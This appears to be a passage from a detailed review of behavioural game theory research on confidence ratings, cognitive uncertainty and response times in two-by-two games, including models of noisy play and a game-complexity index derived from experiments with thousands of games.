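| **You pick R** | 5, 15 | 25, 25 |

Suppose a player picks R and reports low confidence. There are at least four possible reasons:

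1. The player doesn't know what the other player will do. This is strategic uncertainty.
2. The player doubts their own calculation. If the other player picks R with probability 0.7, R earns €19 on average and L earns €16.50, but the player may have got this wrong or simply guessed.
3. The player doesn't know what they want. If the other player picks R with probability 0.6, both actions earn €17 on average, and the better one depends on how much the player minds the risk of getting only €5.
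4. The player fears a bad outcome. They may have no doubt that R is worth the risk and still worry about getting €5.

Cognitive uncertainty, or uncertainty about the best decision for oneself, includes doubts about one's calculations and preferences. Doubt about the opponent counts only if it could change the decision. A player who cares about average earnings should pick R whenever the other player's probability of picking R is above 0.6. If they think this probability could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9, they are uncertain about the other player but not about their own choice. If they think it could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, they may well be uncertain about both. Fear of getting €5 counts only if it makes the player wonder whether to avoid the risk.

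People with the same beliefs can also react differently to depending on someone else. Bruttel and colleagues asked participants how much money they would accept in place of a game's outcome, and compared the answers with those for lotteries with the same payoffs. The median participant was neutral toward strategic uncertainty itself, but pessimistic about getting the better outcome in the stag hunt and optimistic in a market-entry game, where players do better by choosing different actions. A low confidence rating in a stag hunt may therefore partly reflect pessimism as well as a lack of information.

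In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) separated uncertain beliefs from errors in acting on them, using the matching-pennies data that Gonçalves later reanalysed. They estimated how people would have chosen if they had always best-responded to their stated beliefs, and how they would have chosen if their beliefs had been correct but their responses still noisy. Both estimates differed considerably from the actual choices, so both kinds of noise mattered. A confidence rating alone could not have separated the two, because either could lower it.

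### One question, three games

In a follow-up experiment with 500 games, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, asked participants after every choice: "How certain are you that choosing [X] is actually your best decision?" Participants answered on a slider from 0% to 100%. Even a player who makes no mistakes and cares only about their own average earnings could give different answers, depending on what they take "best" to mean:

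| | Best choice given what I know | Will turn out to have been the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% |
| Picking R in a stag hunt, with a firm belief of 0.6 | 100% | 60% |
| Either choice in matching pennies at equilibrium | 50% or 100% | 50% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player might earn $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating if the other player cooperates. If the other player defects, they might earn $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. The player can therefore report 100% confidence in defecting without any idea of what the other will do. Lower confidence could mean that they haven't noticed that defecting always earns more, or that they also care about the other person and aren't sure they want to defect.

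Suppose that in the stag hunt, two players who both pick R now get €30 each instead of €25. One player is sure that the other will pick R with probability 0.6, so R earns €20 on average and L earns €17. This player can be certain that R is the best decision, even though there is a 40% chance that they will wish they had picked L. They will report 100% confidence if they are thinking about the decision, but 60% if they are thinking about how it will turn out. A researcher who takes the 60% as a sign of noisy reasoning will attribute a low precision λ to someone who has calculated exactly.

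In matching pennies, the confidence question has no single right answer, even for a player who understands it as intended. At equilibrium the other player picks each side half of the time, so both choices win equally often. An answer of 100% is defensible because no other choice would be better, and 50% is defensible because the player could just as well have picked the other side. A literal player might even answer 0%, since neither choice beats the other. If half of the players report 50% and half report 100%, the average of 75% doesn't match any player's confidence.

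### Cognitive uncertainty in decisions without an opponent

The question for games grew out of research on individual decisions. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, define cognitive uncertainty as people's subjective uncertainty about which decision maximises their expected utility. (Expected utility is the average value that a person places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.)

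In one experiment, 500 people stated the sure amount of money they valued as much as a lottery, such as a 75% chance of $20. On the next screen, they rated how certain they were that their true valuation lay within 50 cents of that amount. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus this rating. Another 500 people saw balls drawn from one of two bags, estimated the probability that the balls came from a particular bag, and rated how certain they were that the statistically optimal answer was within one percentage point of their own. Everyone also made a forecast about the stock market and rated how certain they were of it.

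People reported some uncertainty about 83% of the lottery valuations, 93% of the answers about the bags and 97% of the forecasts. The more uncertain they were, the less their answers responded to the probabilities. Enke and Graeber's estimates imply that someone with no cognitive uncertainty would value a 10% chance of $20 at about $5.40 and a 90% chance at about $17.10. Someone with cognitive uncertainty of 50% would value them at about $7.20 and $13.60, and so would look like a risk-taker in the first case and unusually cautious in the second.

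Enke and Graeber explain this by supposing that people start from a default answer somewhere in the middle and adjust it towards the answer they reach by thinking. The average answer is then

w × best answer + (1 − w) × default,

where the weight w is smaller when thinking is noisier. They point out that the same formula describes people who think things through with probability w and otherwise answer at random. The ratings therefore do not show which of these processes produced the compressed answers.

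Enke and Graeber tested whether difficulty was the cause by making some problems harder. They wrote the probabilities as arithmetic, for example (7×6/2 − 11)% instead of 10%. This raised cognitive uncertainty by 45% for lotteries and 48% for the bags, and moved the answers further towards the middle. The ratings were also fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.7 when people saw the same problem twice.

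The ratings were less informative about how good a particular answer was. More uncertain people gave more variable answers when a problem was repeated, but the rank correlations were only 0.27 for lotteries and 0.30 for the bags. The rank correlation between uncertainty and distance from the optimal answer was 0.31 for lotteries, where Enke and Graeber took the expected payoff as the optimum, and 0.17 for the bags. People have some awareness of their own noise, but a single rating is a poor guide to how large an error is.

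### What changes in a game

In the lottery experiment, participants knew the probabilities. In a game they must also judge what the other player will do, and it is unclear whether doubts about that judgement should count towards their stated confidence. Enke and Graeber had a similar problem when they asked about the stock market, since nobody knows what it will do next year. They asked about the best guess given the information the person had, so that the rating would reflect doubts about remembering and processing information rather than a lack of information. Zhu and colleagues' question has no such qualification, so participants' ratings could also reflect their ignorance about the other player.

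Confidence in a choice also differs from confidence in a stated value because it depends on the alternative. Suppose someone's best guess is that a lottery is worth $10 to them, and their uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1. They would give a 38% chance that its true value is within 50 cents of $10, so their cognitive uncertainty is 62%. If they have to choose between the lottery and a sure $6, they will be almost 100% certain that the lottery is better. If the sure amount is $10, they will be only 50% certain, even though they are just as unsure of the lottery's value in both cases. Low confidence in a game can likewise mean that the game is hard to work out or that the two actions are nearly equally good.

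In a game with two actions, a player who thinks their chosen action has only a 30% chance of being the better one should switch. If confidence means the probability, at the moment of choice, that the chosen action is better, it should therefore be at least 50%, except when a player who expects a tie answers literally that neither action is better. Zhu and colleagues' slider went down to 0%, which they described as "least confident". A participant who gives 30% may be using the slider to express a feeling of doubt rather than a probability.

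### Does a risky payoff count as doubt?

Researchers disagree about whether people lower their confidence ratings because a decision is difficult or because its outcome is uncertain. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), a study of individual choices, asked 600 people to choose between options, rate their confidence, and then rate eight possible reasons for the choices they were least sure about. The reasons included not understanding the options, using a mental shortcut, having mixed feelings about what they wanted, and finding the options almost equally good.

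For 50% of the risky choices, the top reason was that people could not know what they would get. Only 22% of the risky choices, compared with 52% of the choices without risk, had a top reason that implied the person might have decided badly, such as a misunderstanding or a shortcut. The same rating scale therefore seems to have measured different things in the two kinds of task.

Bernheim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 349 people and a question much closer to the one for games. It asked how certain they were that their choice was the best decision, "given your preferences and the available information". They also checked whether people understood the question. The share of risky choices whose top reason implied a poor decision rose to 38%. The more careful wording seems to have helped, but for most risky choices the top reason still did not imply a poor decision.

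Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, reply that not knowing the outcome can itself make it hard to decide. They ran the survey again with 206 people and asked those who gave not knowing the outcome as a reason what they meant by it. Where it was the top reason, 74% of the answers were that not knowing the payoff made the person unsure which option they preferred. The other 26% were only that the person didn't know how much money they would get. Enke and Graeber also analysed data on 948 choices between a lottery and a sure amount, each of which people faced five times in a row. People were more likely to choose inconsistently when the lottery's payoffs varied more (correlation 0.53).

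The follow-up question offered only two answers, and some participants may have picked the one that sounded more considered. Bernheim and colleagues' data contain evidence that confidence ratings measure both uncertainty about the payoff and the difficulty of deciding. In one set of tasks, people felt less than fully confident and mainly blamed the risk of their chosen option in 50% of cases when they chose the lottery and 26% when they took the safe amount. The 26% should be close to zero if ratings measured only uncertainty about the payoff, and the gap between the two figures should be smaller if they measured only the difficulty of deciding.

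Neither experiment had an opponent. In a game, the other player's choice makes the payoff risky, so a wide range of possible payoffs may lower confidence even when a player is sure of their beliefs and calculation. An experimenter could test this in the stag hunt by telling the player that a computer will pick R with probability 0.6. This would remove any doubt about the belief without changing the payoffs. If the confidence ratings hardly rose, strategic uncertainty could not have been the main reason they were low.

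### Deriving confidence from evidence and time

Evidence accumulation models let us calculate how confident a player should be. In the drift diffusion model, suppose the balance of evidence for A over B drifts at a rate v equal to A's true advantage. After t seconds, the balance Z equals vt plus random noise with variance s²t.

The player doesn't know v. They do know that the payoff gaps in such decisions follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ₀. By Bayes' rule, their updated estimate of v has a mean of Z/(t + s²/σ₀²) and a variance of s²/(t + s²/σ₀²). They choose A if Z is positive and B if it is negative, so their confidence should be the probability that v has the same sign as Z. Dividing the size of the mean by the standard deviation gives

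confidence = Φ(|Z| / (s√(t + s²/σ₀²))),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

If |Z|, s and σ₀ all equal 1, confidence is 76% after 1 second, 69% after 3 seconds and 63% after 8 seconds. Confidence falls even though the balance of evidence is the same each time, because a long wait suggests that the gap between the actions is small. If one action were much better, the balance would probably have reached 1 sooner. To be 76% confident after 8 seconds, the player would need a balance of 2.12.

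Time affects confidence here only because the player doesn't know how hard the decision is. If they knew that one action was better by exactly 0.5, but not which one, a balance of 1 would make them 73.1% confident however long it took to reach. In the basic model, slow choices in the same game are as accurate as fast ones, but a player who has to guess the difficulty will be less confident after a slow one.

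The formula gives the player's confidence that the chosen action has the higher expected payoff, so it leaves out the risk of a bad outcome. In the stag hunt with a firm belief of 0.6 and a gap of €3, confidence approaches 100% as the player gathers more evidence about the gap, even though the chance that the other player picks L stays at 40%.

Confidence also isn't always 50% when two actions are equally good. Suppose a player spends a fixed, long time comparing the two choices in matching pennies at equilibrium. Random noise will make one choice look better, and the player can't distinguish this from a small real difference. Their confidence will be about 75% on average, because they expect exact ties to be rare.

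### Elapsed time as a cue

Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, tested whether people use time in this way. Participants watched a noisy display of moving dots and reported both the direction of motion and their certainty with a single eye movement, so there was no gap between the choice and the rating. Certainty was higher when the motion was stronger and lower when the decision took longer, for both right and wrong answers.

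When Kiani and colleagues changed the display in a way that made decisions slower but no less accurate, people became less certain. This suggests that people treat the time they have taken as a cue in its own right, and that the greater number of errors in slow decisions does not fully explain their lower certainty. Research on the brain makes it plausible that choice and confidence share a source. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recorded neurons involved in accumulating evidence while monkeys judged similar displays. Shortly before the monkeys reported a choice, these neurons also carried information about whether it was correct.

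People may not use time the same way in games. Judging moving dots takes about a second, most of it spent gathering evidence. In a game, a player may spend the time reading the payoff table or taking another step of reasoning, and a player who took longer might be more confident because the extra time let them notice the opponent's dominant strategy. Enke and Graeber found no clear relationship between cognitive uncertainty and the total time people spent on the study, but this finding compares different people rather than decisions by the same person.

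If players base their confidence partly on how long they took to choose, response time and confidence are not independent evidence. Suppose a confusing layout slows players down without making their choices worse. They may take the delay as a sign that the choice was hard and report lower confidence. A researcher who sees long times and low ratings together may then conclude that the payoffs are close, when the layout caused both.

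### Asking before or after the choice

Zhu and colleagues showed the confidence question only after participants had chosen, so the rating in each game could not affect the choice or response time in that game. After the first game, though, participants would have expected the question and may have thought more carefully.

People can also keep thinking after they choose. In the experiment in *A task-independent neural representation of subjective certainty in visual perception*, participants rated their confidence before reporting their choice, because earlier research had found that evidence continues to accumulate after a decision. Under the formula, with s and σ₀ equal to 1, a player who picks A after 1 second with a balance of 1 is 76% confident. If the balance falls to −0.5 during the next second, their confidence in A drops to 39%. A rating below 50% can therefore be sensible if the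 player has changed their mind but can't change the choice.

If players rate their confidence before choosing, the time to the choice includes the time spent on the rating, and the rating may prompt them to check their reasoning. Having players report both at once, as Kiani and colleagues did, avoids the delay between choice and rating. In a game with two actions, players could mark a point on a slider that runs from "certain that A is better" to "certain that B is better", and the half they mark would determine their choice.

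People may also raise their confidence to justify a choice they have made or are about to make. In a Covid-19 field experiment by Marco Islam and Christoph Drobner (summarised in National Affairs' *Thinking about issues*), people randomly assigned a larger incentive to visit a café went more often and thought the risk was lower. They played down the risk before the visit and without new information, so asking players for their confidence before they choose would not necessarily prevent this self-justification. The experiment measured beliefs about risk, not confidence in a decision, but a player who wants to pick R in a stag hunt might similarly persuade themselves that the other player will cooperate, and then report high confidence.

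### Unpaid ratings and paid alternatives

Experimenters usually pay players for their choices but not for their confidence ratings. Zhu and colleagues' participants could earn a bonus from one randomly selected game, and their ratings did not affect it. Enke and Graeber left their ratings unpaid because a payment rule would make the question more complicated and people might misreport their confidence to earn more. But without payment, a careless participant loses nothing by leaving the slider wherever they first clicked.

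Arts, Ong and Qiu (2024), in *Measuring Decision Confidence*, tested a way to measure confidence from choices that affect earnings, without asking about confidence. Their 498 participants chose between a lottery and various sure amounts and reported how confident they were. In a separate task, the participants set the probability of receiving the lottery instead of the sure amount. Someone who is sure which they prefer should choose 0% or 100%, while someone who is unsure may prefer a probability in between.

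The probabilities closely followed the self-reports, with median rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.89. Participants chose probabilities closer to 50% when the lottery had four possible payoffs instead of two, and further from 50% after gaining experience with it. The correlations are less impressive than they look, because the sure amount ranged from nothing to €10, and almost any measure of how much people favour the lottery will fall as that amount rises. The effects of complexity and experience are better evidence, because both affected the probabilities and the ratings.

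This method is hard to use in games because choosing a probability is itself a way to play. In matching pennies, a player who is completely confident in the equilibrium and one who has no idea what to do will both set 50%. In a stag hunt, a player might choose a mixture to reduce the risk of a bad outcome.

Another paid measure lets subjects decline to bet on their judgement. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an experiment in which monkeys judging moving dots could sometimes take a smaller but certain reward instead. Choosing the certain reward indicates low confidence if the only risk is being wrong. In the stag hunt where R earns €20 on average, a cautious player may be sure that R is better than L but still prefer a certain €18. The offer would then measure their attitude to R's 40% chance of earning only €5.

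### Calibration without a correct answer

A person is well calibrated if they are right about 70% of the time when they report 70% confidence. Many people are overconfident. *The many faces of confidence* (Cavalan, 2026) distinguishes overconfidence from confidence sensitivity, which is how informative people's confidence is about their true abilities. The same distinction applies to single choices. Suppose two people each make the right choice 60% of the time. One reports 95% after right choices and 85% after wrong ones, and the other always reports 60%. Only the first person's ratings distinguish right choices from wrong ones, even though that person is overconfident and the other is perfectly calibrated on average.

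Average confidence also differs between groups. In Enke and Graeber's experiments, women reported 5 to 11 percentage points more cognitive uncertainty than men. Women may really have been more uncertain, or men and women may have used the scale differently. Researchers can partly remove differences in scale use by normalising each person's ratings.

Measuring calibration requires a standard for the right choice, and most games have no obvious one. In the original stag hunt, R earns more on average than L if over 60% of the other players pick R, and less if under 60% do. A researcher who uses actual choices as the standard will therefore mark everyone who picked R as wrong if 58% of participants picked it, but as right if 62% did, even if their reasoning was the same in both cases. Paying players according to this standard would also encourage them to report how well they can predict the other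 participants, rather than whether they made the best decision with what they knew.

Researchers could instead check whether each choice was a best response to the player's stated belief. The two standards can give very different results. In Friedman and Ward's experiment, players in one role tended to think that their opponents would overwhelmingly pick one of two actions, but the opponents picked both about equally often. A player with such a belief could choose the best response to it and still choose the action that earned less.

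A dominant strategy is correct whatever the other player does, at least for someone who cares only about their own earnings. Games with dominant strategies therefore come closest to having a right answer. But players don't need to predict their opponent in these games, so someone who is well calibrated in them may be badly overconfident in a stag hunt.

Stated confidence could also be tested against the consistency of a player's choices, which does not require a correct answer. Enke and Graeber validated their certainty ratings for lotteries this way, and less certain people tended to give more variable answers. However, this test would not reveal a mistake that a player makes every time. A level-1 player who never considers the opponent's incentives may choose the same inferior action in every repetition and report 100% confidence each time.

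## A test of both measures across thousands of games

Most of the experiments described so far used a few games that researchers had picked for a purpose. Zhu and colleagues generated their games at random. Their main experiment recorded choices and response times in 2,416 games, with 93,460 choices in all, and a follow-up with 500 new games added confidence ratings. With these data, they could check whether a noise parameter estimated from choices also predicts how long people take and how sure they are.

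### The two experiments

For each two-by-two game, a computer drew a ceiling between 1 and 50, then drew eight whole-number payoffs from 1 up to that ceiling, so some games had much larger payoffs than others. Zhu and colleagues discarded games like matching pennies, which have no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (one in which neither player randomises). They also limited the number of games with a dominant strategy, because these would otherwise have made up most of the sample. This left 1,208 payoff tables, each of which counts as two games because the row and column players face different decisions.

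In December 2023, 4,673 people in the United States each played 20 of the games online, with a new opponent every time and no feedback until the end. Each game received about 39 choices. A point was worth one cent, and one randomly selected game determined the bonus, so choosing an action that was better by 5 points on average raised a participant's expected bonus by a quarter of a cent. The results come from play at very low stakes, and Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves found that people take longer and choose differently when stakes are higher.

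Zhu and colleagues ran the follow-up in April 2024 with 1,008 new participants. They preregistered it by filing a plan before collecting the data. The only change to the procedure was the confidence question after each choice.

### Scoring the models

Each model predicts the share of players who will choose each action. Zhu and colleagues fitted the models on some of the games and scored them on others, using the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. To make these errors easier to interpret, they converted them into a measure called completeness:

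completeness = (error of random play − error of the model) / (error of random play − error of the network).

Random play means predicting 50% in every game. The neural network takes the eight payoffs and predicts the share directly, without any theory of how players think. In the fuller results in Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the average squared error was 0.0875 for random play, 0.0073 for the network, and 0.0218 for a level-1 model with noise and risk aversion. The level-1 model's error was therefore 0.0657 lower than that of random play, which is 82% of the network's improvement of 0.0802. Zhu and colleagues made the same calculation with R², the share of variation explained, and averaged the two results.

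A score of 100% means that a model predicts as well as the network, whose predictions are imperfect but probably close to the best possible. With 39 choices per game, chance alone would produce an average squared error of about 0.004, even if a model predicted the true probabilities exactly.

These are the main scores in the published article:

| Model | What varies from game to game | Completeness |
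|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Nothing | 22% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | Nothing | 82% |
| Level 2, where players may think others are noisier | Nothing | 86% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | Own noise | 91% |
| Level 2, where players may think others are noisier | Own noise and beliefs about others' noise | 96% |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3 | Both kinds of noise and the share of each level | 97% |

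The score for Nash equilibrium is, if anything, too high. In the preprint, the squared error of Nash equilibrium was 0.1625, nearly twice that of random play, so Zhu and colleagues based its completeness on R² alone. Nash equilibrium often predicts that everyone will choose the same action. If 70% do, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.09, while a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.04.

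In the last three models, a neural network takes the payoffs as input and sets some of the parameters in the usual formulas. The network must predict λ from the payoffs of games it was not trained on, so the models are still tested across games, as they would not be if a separate λ were estimated for each treatment. With a positive λ, a model also always predicts that the action it favours will be the more popular one. When Zhu and colleagues let only players' own noise vary, the level-2 model still scored 94%, so the action it favoured must usually have been the more popular one.

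When Zhu and colleagues let only beliefs about others' noise vary, the score was 74%, lower than the 86% with nothing varying. They conclude that variation in players' own noise matters more. They may be right, but the 74% is weak evidence because the more flexible model includes the simpler one as a special case, so its lower score probably reflects a problem with fitting it.

The choices separate fixed noise from game-specific noise much better than they separate theories of reasoning. With fixed parameters, level 2 scored 86%, level 3 scored 86.5%, and a version of quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in which players may misjudge each other's noise scored 86%. When both kinds of noise could vary from game to game, the scores rose to 96%, 94% and 95%.

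### From noise to complexity

In the 96% model, players' own precision averaged 9.28 across games, while the precision they attributed to others averaged 1.09. Players seem to regard others as much noisier than themselves, as Wright and Leyton-Brown also found. The units of precision depend on the model's utility function, so these figures are not comparable with earlier values of λ.

Zhu and colleagues then asked which features of a game go with low precision. They reversed the sign of the estimated own precision, so that higher numbers meant more noise, and regressed it on 18 features of the payoffs. They used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of less useful features to zero. The weighted sum of the remaining features is their complexity index. The preprint gives these weights, each for an increase of one standard deviation in the feature:

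| Feature | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality | Own highest payoff minus the other player's highest | +0.85 |
| Payoff-dominant equilibrium | Whether an equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff | −0.80 |
| Payoff variance | How much the payoff from each action depends on the other player | +0.40 |
| Levels of iterative rationality | Steps before best responses settle, up to 3 | +0.38 |
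| Maximum payoff | Own highest payoff | +0.30 |
| Excess dissimilarity | How far the advantages of the two actions cancel out | +0.28 |
| Asymmetry | Distance from a game in which both players face the same payoffs | −0.09 |

The published article also lists the number of pure-strategy equilibria among the features. The selected features explained 33% of the variation in players' own precision, so the index leaves out two thirds of the differences that the model represents as noise. The features explained only 2% of the variation in beliefs about others' precision.

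### Slower and less sure in complex games

People took longer and were less sure of their choices in games with a higher index. For each game, Zhu and colleagues compared the index with the typical response time and the average rating of cognitive uncertainty, both adjusted for differences between people.

| Measure | Games | Correlation with the index | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, main experiment | 2,416 | 0.21 | 4.4% |
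| Response time, follow-up | 500 | 0.23 | 5.3% |
| Cognitive uncertainty, follow-up | 500 | 0.24 | 5.8% |

All three correlations are statistically significant but small. If the measures are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.21 means that when two games are picked at random, the one with the higher index also has the longer typical response time in about 57% of pairs. For cognitive uncertainty, the figure is 58%. With 500 games, the margin of error is also fairly wide, and the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.24 runs from about 0.16 to 0.32.

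The correlations support reading the noise parameter as difficulty. Zhu and colleagues built the index from choices and payoffs only, so its construction did not guarantee a relationship with response times or confidence ratings. The follow-up also used new games and new people. Response times were longer in the games where players looked noisy, whereas they should have been shorter if players had stopped paying attention and clicked at random.

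*Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking* (2022) instead uses the time people take in repeated games to measure how complex a situation is. Zhu and colleagues measured complexity and time separately, so their approach is the stronger test of whether complexity affects time.

In their discussion, though, they go further and conclude that a noisy best-response model can effectively capture choices, response times and uncertainty. The evidence supports this well for choices. But none of the models they compare predicts response times or confidence ratings, and the index accounts for only about 5% of the variation in either. A rival model might have produced an index that did as well or better.

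### Difficulty or a small payoff gap?

People might also be slow and unsure in these games because the two actions are almost equally good. In the drift diffusion model, this could happen even if λ were the same in every game.

The gap is in fact part of the index. Suppose one action pays a or b, depending on what the other player does, and the other action pays c or d. Excess dissimilarity is then

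|a − c|/2 + |b − d|/2 − |Δ|,

where Δ is the difference between the actions' average payoffs against an opponent who picks at random. In the earlier game where Up pays 11 or 1 and Down pays 2 or 9, this comes to 4.5 + 4 − 0.5 = 8. If Up instead paid 11 or 9 and Down paid 2 or 1, the first two terms would be the same, but Δ would be 8.5 and excess dissimilarity would be zero. The measure is high when the advantages of the two actions nearly cancel, which is also when a level-1 player is close to indifferent.

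For choices, Zhu and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. In both experiments, they compared games in which a level-1 player would see the same gap and found that choices were closer to 50–50 when the index was high. They do not report the same comparison for response times or confidence, so the correlations with those measures could still come partly from small gaps.

Camilo Moore, Germano and Nagel (2026), in *Understanding Human Behavior via Similarity*, had 450 people make a choice in each of the 144 possible versions of a two-by-two game with payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, later used these data as a human benchmark and calculated a simplified complexity index for each game. People chose the action recommended by dominance or equilibrium less often in games with a high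 index (correlation −0.44), but these games also tended to have weaker incentives for that action. The negative correlation disappeared when Ferraz and colleagues adjusted for the recommended action's expected advantage against a random opponent. The adjusted correlation was +0.17, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.32.

This result is a good reason to repeat the original correlations with the payoff gap held constant. It doesn't overturn Zhu and colleagues' findings, because the simplified index has only four features, all with equal weight, and the analysis covers neither response times nor confidence.

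### Other things that look like noise

The size of the payoffs could also affect the index. Suppose 73.1% of players choose the better action in a game where it is better by half a point, and the same share do so in a second game where every payoff is ten times larger and the gap is five points. The logit formula gives λ = 2 in the first game and λ = 0.2 in the second, although people behave identically. Zhu and colleagues' utility function gives less weight to each extra point as payoffs rise, but a single curve may not correct for this equally well in every game. They had expected games with a higher maximum payoff to be less complex, but the weight on maximum payoff came out positive. Larger payoffs could also lengthen response times, because two-digit numbers take longer to read and average.

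The largest weight, on inequality, is also hard to interpret as difficulty, because in the preprint it has opposite signs for the two players. If one player can earn up to 40 points and the other up to 10, inequality makes the same table count as more complex for the first player and less complex for the second. One possible reason is that players who stand to earn more sometimes choose the fairer outcome, and such choices can only count as errors in a model of purely selfish players.

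Camilo Moore and colleagues' results make this plausible. A level-1 rule that breaks ties in favour of the less risky action predicted the most popular choice in 136 of their 144 decisions. When people departed from level-k reasoning, they often chose an action that could lead to an efficient and nearly equal outcome. This could also explain the large negative weight on payoff-dominant equilibria. If one equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff, selfish and fair-minded players can agree on it, so the model has less disagreement to treat as noise.

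Payoff variance could affect the confidence ratings without making a game harder. If Bernheim and colleagues are right, people may report low confidence just because an outcome is risky.

### Does depth of reasoning vary by game?

The 96% model assumes that everyone reasons at level 2 in every game, while the 97% model allows a different mixture of levels in each game. The difference between the models is larger than one percentage point makes it look. In the main experiment, the average squared error was 0.0109 for the 96% model and 0.0096 for the 97% model. When Zhu and colleagues trained both models on the main experiment and tested them on the follow-up, the errors were 0.0102 and 0.0081, a reduction of about a fifth.

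The 97% model also lets people differ within a game, and that alone could explain the improvement, even if people reason equally deeply in every game. A model with the same mixture of levels in every game would help separate these explanations, but Zhu and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

In the 96% model, changing players' beliefs about noise from game to game can also have much the same effect as changing their depth of reasoning. A level-2 player who thinks others choose completely at random has the same beliefs as a level-1 player. In the first game in this reference, a level-2 player with λ = 2 chooses A 73% of the time if they expect the other player to choose at random, 40% if they think the other player has the same λ, and 12% if they expect no errors.

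Other flexible models have the same problem. *ElementaryNet* (2025) examines GameNet, an earlier neural network model of strategic play, and proves that the part meant to represent non-strategic level-0 players can itself reason strategically. When such a network predicts well, we can't tell from the labels on its parts which one reasons strategically.

Response times and confidence could help here, but only with linking assumptions that Zhu and colleagues' models do not contain. Take the earlier case of a game in which 73.1% choose A, either because everyone is equally noisy or because 73.1% are at level 1 and 26.9% at level 2. If each step of reasoning adds time, and players know how likely they are to be wrong, the two explanations predict:

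| | Everyone at level 2, with noise | Levels 1 and 2, with few errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of those who choose A | About 73% | Close to 100% |
| Confidence of those who choose B | About 73% | Close to 100% |
| Response time | About the same for A and B | Longer for B, which takes another step |

The single-level prediction for time comes from the basic drift diffusion model. With constant caution, that model also predicts similar times and confidence for games with the same split between A and B. If depth of reasoning varies, games with the same split could differ in both. Games where more people reason at high levels should take longer, and people could be confident even when their choices are evenly divided.

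The fitted models will rarely differ this sharply, because the 97% model includes noise as well as a mixture of levels. A researcher could still compare games with similar choice shares and check whether those with a higher estimated average level have longer response times. The researcher could then use the confidence ratings to check whether people disagree in a game because they are unsure or because they are sure of different answers. Zhu and colleagues have made their data public, so this would not require a new experiment.

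Nobody appears to have tested both measures across thousands of games yet. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) reuses the choices from all 2,416 games, but only to test how well language models predict them. Camilo Moore and colleagues recorded response times, with a median of 4.5 seconds per decision, but used them only to describe the experiment. They also had each person make all 144 choices, so their data could be used to estimate how a person's level changes between games.

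*Machine Learning as a Tool to Detect and Validate Anomalous 2x2 Games* (Baron et al., 2026) registers a new experiment with 200 participants and 120 games. A computer generated 80 games to expose failures of the standard models, and the other 40 come from an existing database. The researchers plan to record response times and ask participants how difficult they found each game. But their main comparison of Nash equilibrium, QRE, level-k and machine learning covers only how well each predicts choices, and response time and difficulty are secondary outcomes. Perceived difficulty also differs from confidence, since someone can find a game hard and still be sure they have solved it.

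## Normalising within persons and averaging across them

Zhu and colleagues wanted to compare games rather than people, so they needed one response time and one confidence rating for each game. About 39 people played each game in the main experiment and about 40 in the follow-up. They differed in how fast they worked and how they used the rating scale. Adjusting for these differences makes the games comparable, but it also removes some of the variation between people that models of strategic play are meant to explain.

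### From seconds to one score per game

Zhu and colleagues processed the response times in four steps:

1. They took the natural logarithm of each time.
2. They subtracted the average of that person's log times.
3. They divided the result by the standard deviation of that person's log times. This gives a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a time lies above or below the person's own average.
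4. They took the median z-score of everyone who played the game.

They also normalised the confidence ratings within each person, presumably with the same formula but without the logarithm, and took the mean for each game.

Taking logs limits the influence of very long times. Suppose a person takes 4, 8 and 16 seconds in three games, then 256 seconds in a fourth because the phone rings. In the first three games alone, the z-scores of the 4-second and 16-second games are about 2 apart, with or without logs. Including the fourth game reduces that gap to 0.76 with logs and 0.10 without them.

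Taking logs also turns equal ratios into equal differences, which suits some theories better than others. If an extra step of reasoning takes 5 seconds, it doubles the time of someone who would otherwise take 5 seconds but adds only a quarter to the time of someone who would otherwise take 20. In log times, the step then seems to matter much more for the first person.

Subtracting each person's average is necessary because each participant played only 20 of the 2,416 games, so some games had slower players than others by chance. A game could otherwise look complex just because a few slow people played it. Differences between people can be large. *Beyond Group Means and Into the World of Individuals* (2025) reports an experiment in which the range of response times varied drastically between people but stayed roughly the same for each person across all eight conditions.

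Dividing by the standard deviation stops people with erratic times from having more influence than others. It serves a similar purpose for confidence, because some people use the whole scale and others only a small part. Someone who reports 50%, 60% and 70% gets the same normalised scores as someone who reports 96%, 97% and 98%.

Taking the median protects the game's score from response times that interruptions have made long enough to stand out even after these steps. A mean is less risky for confidence because ratings must fall between 0% and 100%, although normalising them can still produce extreme scores.

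### What the scores leave out

Suppose one person takes 4, 8 and 16 seconds in three games, and another takes 10, 20 and 40 seconds in the same games. Each time is double the one before it, so both people's log times have z-scores of −1, 0 and 1. The slower person no longer has more weight in the results, but the scores also don't show that this person took two and a half times as long in every game.

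If one person takes longer than another only because they read more slowly, normalising loses nothing of interest. But if they take longer because they reason through more steps in every game, normalising removes the difference that a theory of player types predicts. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier estimated 5 seconds per level in the beauty contest by comparing different people who each played once. They could not have done this with normalised times, because a single time has no standard deviation.

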